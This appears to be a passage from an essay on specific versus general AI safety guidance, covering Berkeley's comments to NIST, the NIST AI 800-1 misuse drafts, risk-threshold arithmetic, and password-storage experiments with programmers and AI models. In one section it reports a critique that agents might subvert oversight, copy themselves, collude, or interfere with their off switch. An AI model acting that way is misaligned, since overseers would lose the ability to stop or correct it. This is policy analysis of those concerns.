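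Other parts of that text are closer to prompts for discussion. One list contains questions based on articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as how a system could affect people's right to decent work. A thoughtful team could learn a lot from such a question, but an auditor could verify only that the team had written an answer.

### What NIST took up

UC Berkeley suggested that NIST list the paper as a reference in the Playbook, or go further and copy or adapt the paper's procedures. The letter also proposed changes to the framework's wording. Comparing these requests with NIST's published text shows fairly well what kind of detail the agency was willing to accept.

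| Berkeley's request | NIST's published text |
|---|---|
| Keep the advice to stop development and deployment in the worst cases until the risks are "sufficiently mitigated" | Keeps the advice, but with "sufficiently managed" |
| Show that "the product to be deployed" is safe, instead of the "deployed product" | "The AI system to be deployed" |
| Add "abuse/misuse" to a passage on unexpected or adversarial use | "use (or abuse or misuse)" |
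| Measure all identified risks, not only the most significant | Measure the risks listed under Map, "starting with the most significant" |
| Plan responses to all identified risks | Plan responses to high-priority risks |
| List the paper as a reference for Map 1.1 and Map 5.1 | Lists it under Map 5.1 |
| Put the misuse procedure in the Playbook under Map 1.1 or Map 5.1 | Does not include it in the suggested actions for either |

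A match does not prove that the letter caused the change, since many people commented on the draft and some may have asked for the same things. But the letter seems likely to have influenced one sentence. NIST had written in the draft that organisations "will want to" identify and track emergent risks. The Berkeley group thought this might not be accurate and suggested saying instead that doing so would enhance organisations' risk management. NIST published almost exactly the suggested sentence.

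The short change about deployment is useful because a company could have read the draft as allowing it to release a chatbot first and demonstrate its safety later. The published wording suggests that the demonstration should come before release. The change from "mitigated" to "managed" weakens the guidance, because accepting a risk is one of NIST's four ways of responding to it.

NIST adopted less of the misuse procedure. On the Playbook's *Map* page, NIST warns that people may misuse widely deployed tools whatever the developer intended, and asks companies to consider "unanticipated purposes" along with the intended ones. Berkeley had suggested a follow-up question about what perverse behaviour a system's objectives might reward, such as a recommendation algorithm learning to show people extremist content because it keeps them watching. The published list of actions does not include that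 question. Under Map 5.1, NIST suggests setting up processes for red-teaming, but without Berkeley's detail about participants, stages and sources.

The Barrett paper is one of five references at the end of the Map 5.1 entry, so a conscientious engineer can still find the procedure, but a firm that wants to do only the minimum has no reason to read the references.

Another commenter, the security company Adversa AI, asked NIST to add a subcategory under Map 1 for threat modelling, the systematic study of who might attack a system and how. None of the six subcategories that NIST published under Map 1 is about threat modelling.

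NIST accepted changes that made general statements clearer and mostly declined text that would have given readers a procedure to follow. A preference for general guidance explains this better than a shortage of staff does, because NIST could have copied the Berkeley text with little drafting. It would still have had to review the text and defend it to companies in very different industries.

The Berkeley researchers saw some value in the framework. Their letter had predicted that organisations of various sizes would be able to act on the Playbook. Newman (2023), in *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, called Map 1.1 arguably one of the framework's most important entries and praised its emphasis on documentation. Newman argued that records about AI systems were often haphazard and that better ones would help organisations prepare for outside audits. This is the best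 answer to the complaint that the framework mainly produces paperwork, because an auditor has little to examine without records. But it depends on an audit taking place and on somebody acting on the findings.

### Tripling the compute and testing again

Barrett and colleagues made a bolder proposal for the most capable models, which was that developers should increase training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, by no more than three times at a step and test the model after each one. Larger models sometimes acquire abilities that their developers did not predict, and small steps give testers a chance to notice them before the developer builds a far larger model. The researchers offered this as an example for a later NIST profile on general-purpose AI, because they thought proper guidance would take more time to develop.

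This instruction is closer to a mitigation than the misuse procedure is, because it changes how a developer builds the model. It also contains a number that an inspector could compare with computing records. A developer that wanted to use 81 times as much compute as it used for its last model would have to stop and test at 3, 9 and 27 times the old amount.

A developer could claim to have followed the instruction either by training a separate model at each stage or by pausing a single training run, but the two methods use very different amounts of compute. Three separate intermediate models would use 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 units, which adds about 48% to the 81 units for the final model. Pausing a single run at the same points would add little compute, but tests of a half-trained model may not show what the finished one can do.

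It is also unclear what the starting point is. A natural reading is that the limit is three times the training compute of the developer's own last model, but a new company has no last model, and a company that has fallen behind would have to take extra steps to reach a level its competitors had already tested. The limit also does not cover improvements that need no additional training compute, such as better data or methods that let a model reason for longer before answering, so a developer could make a model much more dangerous without triggering a test.

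The instruction limits each increase in compute to a factor of three, but it does not specify which abilities to test for, how thoroughly to test or, most importantly, which results should stop the next increase. A developer could triple its compute, spend an afternoon on red-teaming, record an alarming new ability and triple its compute again. To prevent this, the instruction would need a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which the developer does not proceed. Numerical thresholds later became a point of dispute over NIST's guidance on misuse of powerful models.

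The instruction is precise about what was easy to count, and some of its gaps would be easy to close. A drafter could use one paragraph to define the starting point and require separate models. Choosing tests and a stopping point is much harder because it requires knowledge about dangerous abilities that was scarce in 2022.

### Berkeley's own profiles

In 2023, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile for general-purpose AI of the kind the researchers had recommended, without waiting for NIST to write one. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes version 1.1 as the first annual update. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) also refer readers to a shorter quick guide and to a document that matches the profile's guidance to major standards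 and regulations.

Writing for a narrower group of developers avoids much of the problem in the 2022 footnote. Regular updates address the objection that specific guidance goes out of date. The 2022 letter shows why they are necessary. It named BERT, CLIP, GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and PaLM as examples of large, cutting-edge systems, and four years later none of them is close to the frontier. A university centre can revise such a list whenever it likes, while a legislature would probably take much longer. However, the centre cannot make developers read the new version.

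Outsiders can test a profile on a released model by comparing the developer's public documents with each step. This can show whether the instructions are clear and whether the developer has published enough for others to check whether it followed them. It can't show that the profile would have changed how the developer built the model. Evidence of that would have to come from inside a company, for example a release that managers postponed because of a bad result on one of the profile's tests.

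In February 2026 the Berkeley centre extended the approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), Newman and five co-authors argue in the new profile that approaches designed around a single model cannot adequately address the risks of systems that make their own decisions and may generate their own sub-goals.

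A critic soon objected that the profile had not moved far enough from those approaches. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that the risks in the profile are real, including agents that subvert oversight, copy themselves or collude with one another. But it argues that the proposed controls assume that the problem they are supposed to address doesn't exist. An off switch works only if the agent can't interfere with it, and an agent capable of subverting oversight might interfere.

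If the criticism is right, specifying where the switch must be, who may use it and how often to test it would not help much, because a cooperative agent would pass every test. The instruction would also have to cover which systems and permissions the agent can change. Otherwise an inspector could confirm that a company had installed the switch and still not know whether anyone could stop the agent.

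## NIST's draft guidance on misuse of powerful models

The Berkeley limit on training compute did not specify a test result that would make a developer stop. In July 2024 NIST published draft guidance that told developers to set their own stopping points. By September researchers and trade groups were arguing over whether anyone could tell when a developer had passed one. NIST rewrote the passage in January 2025.

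*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or NIST AI 800-1, has so far had two drafts, the first in 2024 and a revision in 2025. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, wrote the guidance under an executive order from President Biden. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that is very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

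The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses the companies that first develop such models, because they know the most about the models' design and control their first release. It covers only deliberate misuse that endangers the public, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A chatbot that gives a method of self-harm to a user in crisis mostly falls outside it.

### From objective to documentation

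Each draft sets seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse before training to telling the public how the developer manages it. NIST lists practices for each objective. For each practice, it gives recommendations for doing it well and lists documentation that could show whether the developer did it. The second draft has 20 practices.

Objective 4 of that draft, for example, is to measure the misuse risk of planned deployments, and one of its two practices is to red-team the model's safeguards. NIST gives nine recommendations for this. The developer should give the red team a clear task, a measure of success and at least as much information as an attacker would have, and should compare the team's expertise, resources and time with an attacker's. The documentation covers the team's goal, members, resources and access to the model, and how far the team got.

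This is much more than Manage 1.3 in NIST's general framework offers. An auditor could check whether a team testing for biological misuse included a biologist and how many weeks it worked. But NIST does not specify how many weeks are enough, or at what red-team success rate a developer should hold back the release.

An appendix lists specific mitigations, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that detect and block misuse, and offering the model through an online service before letting anyone download its weights (the full set of parameters). NIST warns that these measures vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should rely on them only when there is evidence that they work.

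A developer may also replace any practice with another if it can explain why the alternative works at least as well. A company with a better method therefore doesn't have to wait for NIST to revise the guidance.

### More detail, but no thresholds

Practice 2.1 of the first draft reads: "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable." Developers were to define a risk threshold for each threat profile, a combination of a malicious actor, a harmful task and the model abilities that would help the actor do it. The suggested documentation was the thresholds themselves.

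In the second draft, Practice 2.1 is about matching the model's expected capabilities to suitable mitigations. The developer considers the risk in light of its "organizational risk tolerances" and documents the criteria it used and why the mitigations are adequate. Several other passages changed too:

| Topic | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Define a threshold for each threat profile | Consider the organisation's risk tolerances |
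| Release with risk not adequately managed | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence among other factors |
| Threat profiles | Specify the actor, the task and the relevant capabilities | Also set out the chain of tasks that leads to harm, and how the model helps with each |
| Particular dangers | No separate treatment | Appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse |
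| Other companies | Briefly mentioned | Steps for cloud providers, app stores, model-hosting sites and others |

The text therefore became more specific about what developers should analyse and less specific about what should make them stop.

The loss of the thresholds matters less than it may seem, because a developer could have chosen lax ones. Still, if a company had published a limit, outsiders could have compared its later decisions with it. An explanation of why the company's mitigations are adequate is easier to change afterwards.

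### The comments

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Some wanted much more detail. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) that developers needed more specific recommendations on threat profiles, risk thresholds and bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The second draft has more on threat profiles, but it adds little on bounties beyond a suggestion to look at software vendors' existing programmes, and its guidance on thresholds is less specific than the first draft's.

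The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned about advanced AI, wanted numerical risk limits. MIRI (2024) gave the example of a developer committing not to deploy a model in a way that carried more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the deaths of more than 1,000 people. It suggested basing such limits on those of other high-stakes industries. It also wanted independent experts and the public to scrutinise the limits, and ideally a qualified third party to set or approve them.

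MIRI conceded in the same passage that there is no good way to tell whether a model has crossed a probabilistic threshold. It feared that developers would use unprincipled arguments to claim they were within the limit. It also feared that these arguments would become standard for other dangers, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals, where the arguments would be even less valid.

The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), a trade group with nearly 400 members, responded differently to the weakness of measurement. It asked NIST to supply technical guidance where it existed and to label the remaining practices "aspirational". NIST did not adopt the label, but it added a footnote to the second draft acknowledging that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science.

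MIRI and SIIA agreed that nobody could measure these risks well. MIRI concluded that when a powerful model's abilities are uncertain, it may be wrong to release it widely. SIIA concluded that NIST should expect less of developers until methods improve. They disagreed about whether developers should bear the burden of this uncertainty by holding the model back, or the public should bear it by living with a risk of unknown size. SIIA's label would be accurate, and it would help a small firm see which practices have established methods. But the practices without a known method include those meant to prevent the worst harms, so companies would have the most freedom where a mistake could kill the most people.

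SIIA also objected that the draft treated dual-use models as if they were all alike. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) made a related request to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots.

These objections had some support from people who wanted strict treatment of the most powerful models. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models of the size in NIST's definition, and they thought few if any of these posed a serious risk at the time. The five researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and two of them also co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*. They wanted developers of the most capable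 models to do more and other developers to do less. NIST could, for instance, combine a rule for clear cases with a principle for doubtful ones. It could state that any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations probably falls within the guidance, and leave the rest of the definition somewhat open.

The GovAI researchers opposed MIRI's approach to thresholds, in which a developer decides whether to deploy a model by comparing an estimate of its risk with a risk threshold. Working through MIRI's example shows why such a comparison is hard to trust.

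### Working out a 1 in 1,000 chance

Suppose a developer has to decide whether a new model meets MIRI's limit and, for simplicity, considers only the danger of a terrorist attack with a weapon the model helped to build. In the second draft, NIST asks developers to consider how many malicious actors there are, what tools they already have, what physical barriers they face and how well society could defend itself. A simple version of this assessment needs four estimates. The figures here are invented.

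| What the developer must estimate | Best guess | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously try to use the model for such an attack | 10 | Police and intelligence records, mostly secret |
| Chance that a group gets past the safeguards | 10% | Red-teaming, if the team resembles real attackers |
| Chance that the model's help turns a plan that would have failed into a workable attack | 1% | Trials of people with and without the model on safe substitute tasks |
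| Chance that a workable attack kills more than 1,000 people | 5% | A few past attacks, and simulations |

The risk is roughly 10 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the limit.

Suppose each estimate could be three times too high or too low, which is generous given the evidence. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the true risk could be as low as 1 in 160,000 or as high as 1 in 25. Errors usually partly cancel, though. If they are independent, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value (assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 90% range for the result is about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 220. The model then has about a 30% chance of being over the limit.

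The result also depends on how the developer summarises this range. The middle value, 1 in 2,000, passes. The average fails at about 1 in 820 because the high values raise it. MIRI's wording doesn't specify which to use. The average is the better choice for a limit on the overall chance of disaster, but a developer eager to release could report the middle value without changing any estimates. It could also lower its guess about the number of attackers from ten groups to five, and few outsiders would have the evidence to object.

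Observers could not settle the matter from experience in time either. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 comparable releases without such a disaster. Engineers can verify very low failure rates for valves or relays because they can test thousands of them and keep records of those in service.

The limit applies to each deployment separately, so even perfect estimates would not cap the total risk across deployments. If the industry made 20 releases a year, each exactly at the limit and independent of the others, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 2% a year and 18% over ten years.

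MIRI's commitment is worded as a specific instruction with two exact numbers, but an outsider cannot check whether a developer has followed it. An inspector can check a rule that a chatbot must pass 495 of 500 questions by asking the questions again. Under MIRI's commitment, the inspector could only read the developer's argument and decide whether it was reasonable, as under a general principle. The number may make things worse if readers mistake "below 1 in 1,000" for a measurement.

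A numerical limit would still have some uses. If a developer has to write down four estimates, a critic can challenge each one, but can do very little with a statement that the risk is "adequately managed". A limit could also rule out a model whose risk is too high even on optimistic assumptions, though it is least useful for models close to the limit.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases

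Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to cover thresholds more broadly and to include capability thresholds, which link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. An inspector could check every part of a threshold like this invented one: "If beginners using the model complete more than half of a safe substitute for a dangerous laboratory task, the developer does not release the model until its safeguards have withstood a four-week attack by an outside red team." Alongside its numerical limit, MIRI similarly proposed firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model crosses "red lines" in specific tests. Frontier developers have put capability thresholds in their own safety policies.

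The new Practice 2.1 partly resembles a capability threshold. It links capabilities to mitigations, but each developer decides how capable a model must be before a given mitigation becomes necessary.

A capability threshold is easier to check because it depends on how a model performs on a test rather than on how likely a disaster is, but it is only as reliable as the test. In a list of open questions about AI measurement, NIST notes that benchmarks are often claimed to measure an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, when they measure something narrower, such as accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. Similarly, a model could fail a substitute laboratory task and still give useful help with a real one.

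NIST warned in both drafts that a simple test can suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. MIRI pointed out that testers may also make the opposite error, concluding that a model lacks abilities they failed to draw out. The second draft still illustrates the problem only with a false alarm, but it recommends that testers get the best performance they can by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or fine-tuning the model, and that they allow for attackers who would put in more effort. This advice is especially important with a capability threshold, since a developer who wants to stay below it has a reason not to test thoroughly.

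MIRI and the GovAI researchers also recommended safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. GovAI's researchers wanted one before deployment for the most capable models, and MIRI wanted independent assessors to review one for the most severe risks. A safety case puts the burden on the developer to show that the model is safe, but it doesn't remove the measurement problem, because the argument could contain the same weak estimates as the table above. The outcome would depend on reviewers with the knowledge to reject a weak argument and the power to enforce that decision, and NIST could provide neither through a voluntary document.

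In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, called the draft a "marked improvement" and praised its recommendations for companies other than model developers. But it wanted NIST to encourage developers to use independent experts for threat profiles, tests and red teams, because employees have a stake in the result. It warned that vague or high-level documentation can easily fail its purpose, and asked NIST to explain what each document is for and who should read it. A file for engineers needs different contents from a report for the public. CDT was also concerned that monitoring for misuse could expose users' private conversations, and it favoured methods that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated data.

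### Guidance since the second draft

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order the same month the second draft appeared. Comments on the draft closed in March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) described the draft as still active as of August 2025.

The institute has changed its name twice. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that June the Secretary of Commerce told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The organisation is now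 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and "SI" in its recent titles means the same as "AI" in earlier ones.

Much of the Center's work since then has been on measurement. It took comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers tests that computers run and score automatically. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST has also published a paper on statistical models that estimate the uncertainty in test results more precisely. These methods can estimate how far off a benchmark score might be, but not how many groups will try to misuse a model, so they would reduce only some of the uncertainty in MIRI's example.

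Other work deals with particular dangers. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark produced in partnership with the Center to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The same month, the Center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on AI agents, which the misuse drafts had barely covered. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that break the limits set for it, when neither its operator nor an attacker told it to.

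The ten voluntary practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume work, which gives developers a definite point at which to change the system. Another is to notify the government. The agencies could link the practices to specific entries in NIST's cybersecurity framework because security teams have established ways of monitoring systems, preserving evidence and shutting down unwanted activity. In 2024, there were no comparably established methods for estimating the chance that a model would help somebody kill 1,000 people.

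On 24 November 2026 the Center released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers one part of that estimate, and invited comments until 22 February 2027. Uplift, which corresponds to the third row of the table, is how much more people can do with a model's help. Researchers can measure it by comparing how well two groups do the same task, one with access to a model and one without. Better studies of this kind could make capability thresholds more meaningful, though under voluntary guidance each developer would still decide how much uplift is too much.

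## Experiments with programmers and surgical teams

Researchers can test written guidance with the same kind of two-group comparison that they use to measure uplift. They have seldom done this with AI developers, but they have done it repeatedly with programmers writing code to store passwords. Password storage is a suitable task because experts largely agree on what is safe and can score the result by reading the code. Studies of surgical teams provide evidence on a larger scale and about a more important outcome, patient deaths, which hospitals record.

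### Scoring a stored password

If a website stores its users' passwords in readable form, anyone who steals the database can log in as any of them. A careful developer instead runs each password through a hash function, which produces a string from which nobody can practically recover the password, and stores only that string. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored string.

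A thief can still guess common passwords, hash the guesses and look for matches. Developers have two standard defences. They add a random value (a salt) to each password before hashing it, so the thief has to attack each account separately, and they repeat the hashing thousands of times, so each guess takes longer. Older functions such as MD5 run so fast that a single unsalted pass gives little protection.

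*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) scores programs on these practices from 0 to 7. A program earns points for hashing, salting, a long enough hash, enough repetitions, a random salt of sufficient length, and a function that uses a lot of memory. A program that stores passwords as plain text scores 0, and 6 points correspond to industry best practice.

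### What happened when somebody asked

The Bonn researchers had 20 computer science students write the registration code for a university social network. The students had a working day and could look up anything on the web. The researchers told ten of them that the study was about password storage and instructed them in the task description to store the passwords securely. They told the other ten that the study was about how easy certain programming frameworks were to use.

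None of the ten students in the second group protected the passwords. Of the ten students the researchers had asked to protect them, seven hashed the passwords and four scored six points.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) then enlarged the sample to 40 in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, keeping 18 of the original students, so the two studies are not independent. The pattern held, but the students knew they were in a laboratory, and many who had left passwords exposed said they would have protected them for a real employer.

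In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested that excuse by posing as a start-up that had lost its developer. They paid 43 freelancers from an online marketplace €100 or €200 each to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photographs. They asked about half of them to store passwords securely.

| Participants | Asked: hashed | Asked: best practice | Not asked: hashed | Not asked: best practice |
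|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students (2017) | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 40 students (2018, including 18 from 2017) | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 43 freelancers (2019, first submission) | 13 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 4 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Without a request, the freelancers did slightly better than the students, and with one they did about as well. The request's effect is unlikely to be due to chance, even in samples this small. Paying €200 instead of €100 had no clear effect on security, but each group had only about ten people, so the researchers could have detected only a large effect.

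Later work makes it harder to dismiss the finding as a laboratory artefact. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the freelancer study but advertised it as research, and found that the earlier deception had made no large difference. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) added 36 developers employed by companies. These developers stored passwords more safely than the students overall, but they too did significantly better when asked for security. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reported a similar effect when 44 freelancers reviewed somebody else's insecure code instead of writing their own.

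The programming tasks were all small, and most of the research came from one group. A company with a security team and a review process might catch a plain-text password before release.

### "Securely" is still a general principle

"Store the passwords securely" is itself a general principle, though about a narrow subject, so these experiments compare a general principle with no instruction about security. They don't show that specific instructions work better than general ones. The instruction raised the share who hashed the passwords from none to 60% among students and from 18% to 62% among freelancers. General wording therefore did change what developers did in this setting, where it appeared in the description of the job they were about to do.

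Developers given the principle produced good work much less often. Fewer than half of the students who received it reached best practice, and only about a quarter of the freelancers did. The first submissions from the 21 freelancers included several misreadings of the principle. Three left the passwords in plain text despite the request. Three used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different alphabet, so anyone can reverse it. Two encrypted the passwords, so a thief who found the key could read them all. One freelancer who had chosen encryption thought it would be "almost impossible to break". Another five used MD5 without a salt or repetitions.

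The students failed in a different way. Six of the 20 who received the request never tried to protect the passwords, and they blamed technical trouble with the rest of the task. They had planned to get the page working first and add security afterwards.

A more specific request would be "use bcrypt with a cost setting of at least 10". Bcrypt is a slow hash function, and the usual software for it generates the salt automatically. A programmer who followed this instruction with a standard library would have scored six points even without understanding why, and Base64 would not have satisfied it. A reviewer could check compliance by reading a line or two of code. However, none of these studies gave participants such an instruction, so the best-known experiments lack the comparison that matters most to the dispute over AI guidance.

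The choice of framework provides some indirect evidence, because a good default works like a detailed instruction that somebody has already carried out. Half of the students used Spring, which includes a ready-made password encoder with sensible settings, and half used JavaServer Faces, where they had to assemble the protection themselves. Among the students whom the researchers had asked for security, seven of ten Spring users hashed the passwords, and all seven scored six. Five of ten JavaServer Faces users hashed them, with scores from two to six. The difference in scores was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but Naiakshina's thesis reports a significant framework effect among both students and company developers.

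Yet none of the ten Spring users in the unasked group found the encoder. The right tool was available to them, but they had no reason to look for it.

Two experiments described in the freelancer paper come closer to testing specific advice. Wijayarathna and Arachchilage had ten developers improve a simple application's password storage with one named function, scrypt, and identified 63 usability problems in the process. Naming the method did not make it easy to apply. Gorski and colleagues built warnings into a programming library, so that programmers who wrote insecure code immediately saw what was wrong and what to do. Of the participants who received a warning, 73% improved their code.

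### Writing one's own plan, or reading a code of ethics

Under a risk management framework, an organisation typically writes its own plan. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) ran what was in effect a small test of that approach. They recruited 138 people online, all with programming experience, and asked them to write a short piece of code to store a password. They told 61 to write a specification first, in any form they liked, and let the other 77 start immediately.

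The planners scored an average of 1.03 on the seven-point scale and the others 0.47. The difference was statistically significant but small, and both averages were very poor. Of the 138 participants, 85 scored zero and two, both planners, reached best practice. Participants received £5 and could write rough pseudocode, so some may have left out details they would have included in a real program. Even so, participants who did not know how to store a password could not learn how by writing a plan.

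Hallett and colleagues conclude that lists of what developers must do are not working. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they never gave anyone a list. Most participants had evidently never seen the existing official guidance or had forgotten it. The experiment didn't test whether having it on the screen would have helped them.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a much broader text in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* In its code, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, asks its members to avoid harm, be honest and respect privacy, among other things. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical choices at work. They told some participants to consider the code when answering and observed no effect compared with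 a control group.

The code may have had no measurable effect because most people already know that they should be honest, whereas many programmers had not thought of secure storage until they were asked for it. The stories were also hypothetical, and people might act differently under a deadline from how they answered. The experiment did not test whether a code helps an employee who wants something to cite in an argument with a manager. But the null result is evidence against the idea that reading good principles is enough to change judgement.

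### Examples that people can copy

Naiakshina and colleagues recorded what the 40 students copied from the web, and found that all 12 who hashed the passwords had copied the code for it rather than working it out from theory. None of the 23 students who had copied no password code protected the passwords. Nine of the 12 found current examples and scored six. Another correctly followed a detailed tutorial from 2013 and used 1,000 repetitions, when NIST's newer advice was at least 10,000.

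Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe a 2016 experiment on the sources programmers consult. They gave 54 people with some Android experience, most of them students, four programming tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. Some could use only the official Android documentation, some only two books, and some only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The rest could use any source. Each task had at least one safe and one unsafe solution, and the researchers confirmed in advance that every source contained a safe one.

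In one task, programmers had to connect securely to a server whose certificate, the file that proves its identity, named the wrong website. They could safely make an exception for that one certificate. Accepting every certificate also made the error message disappear, but it would let an attacker impersonate the server.

The researchers checked security only in programs that worked:

| Source allowed | Working programs | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
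|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |

The groups were nearly equal in size, and the official documentation and Stack Overflow groups produced the same number of programs that were both working and secure. The official documentation ranked as the safest source by percentage, and Stack Overflow as the most dangerous, because Stack Overflow users also produced 17 insecure programs. The documentation users more often failed to produce a working program, solving only 40% of their tasks, against 67% for the Stack Overflow users.

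Many of those who failed had understood the principle. Some participants with books or official documentation could explain what a safe solution had to do but could not write the code. One complained, "match signature, but don't know syntax". Participants who used Stack Overflow found code that ran, but often couldn't tell what it did. Of the 20 relevant discussions with ready-made code, ten offered only insecure code, and just three of those ten mentioned the danger.

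In a real job, a programmer who cannot use the documentation will turn to another source. The free-choice group spent more time in the official documentation than on Stack Overflow, but they often pasted in a Stack Overflow answer as time ran out, and their results resembled those of the Stack Overflow group. Safe but abstract advice may therefore protect few people once they can look elsewhere. The book group did best overall, with 27 secure programs, but only one person in the free-choice group opened a book.

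The experiment did not isolate the effect of specificity, since the sources also differ in length, authority and ease of searching. It does suggest that developers use concrete examples whether or not the examples are correct. This makes mistakes in a standard more harmful, because developers would copy a bad example from an official document at least as readily as one from a website. Acar and colleagues recommend that official documentation include more examples of secure code that people can paste directly, chosen by looking at the questions programmers ask.

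### When an AI system writes the code

Much of this research predates the AI systems that now write a large share of software. These systems may have solved the problem, since they are trained on guides to password storage and don't need to search for one. To find out, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the password studies with 21 students and 80 freelancers. They divided participants into four groups: one received no special instruction, one was told to use an AI tool of its choice, one was told to store the passwords securely, and one received both instructions.

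Many participants used an AI assistant without being asked to, but they still tended to neglect security unless the task mentioned it. Among the freelancers, the security instruction significantly improved scores, and adding the instruction to use AI did not weaken its effect. Participants given both instructions scored higher than those who did not use AI at all. The assistant seems to have supplied the knowledge that the freelancers of 2019 lacked, but only after someone mentioned security. The student part of the study took place in 2023, and newer assistants may address security without being prompted.

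Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) tested models without a human programmer in *BaxBench*, a set of 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. The researchers ran each program to see whether it worked and then attacked it. They compared three versions of the instructions, which closely match the dispute over AI guidance. One did not mention security, one gave a general reminder to follow good security practice, and one listed the particular weaknesses to avoid in that task.

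Reminders made the working programs safer, and the specific list helped most. But models that received the list also wrote more programs that did not work, so part of the gain in security came with a loss of function, as it had for people with the Android documentation. The researchers describe the list as an oracle, because a developer would not normally know beforehand which weaknesses a program will have. Somebody with that knowledge has to write the list, which is the burden Kaplow attributed to rules. The models in the original paper are from early 2025 and now old, so the differences between the three prompts are more informative than the scores.

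Longer instructions can also get in the way. Programmers often include a file in a project that tells coding agents how to work there, for instance which tests to run. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found that agents generally followed these files, but that the files tended to reduce the share of tasks solved and raised the cost by more than 20%, because the agents spent effort on requirements that the task did not need. The researchers measured whether the agents solved the task, not whether the code was safe. Irrelevant instructions in safety guidance would probably also waste effort, even if the reader followed them perfectly.

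### The surgical checklist

Thousands of hospitals use the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which gives surgical teams specific instructions. The team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, make sure that antibiotics have been given in time, and count the sponges and needles. They also introduce themselves by name and role.

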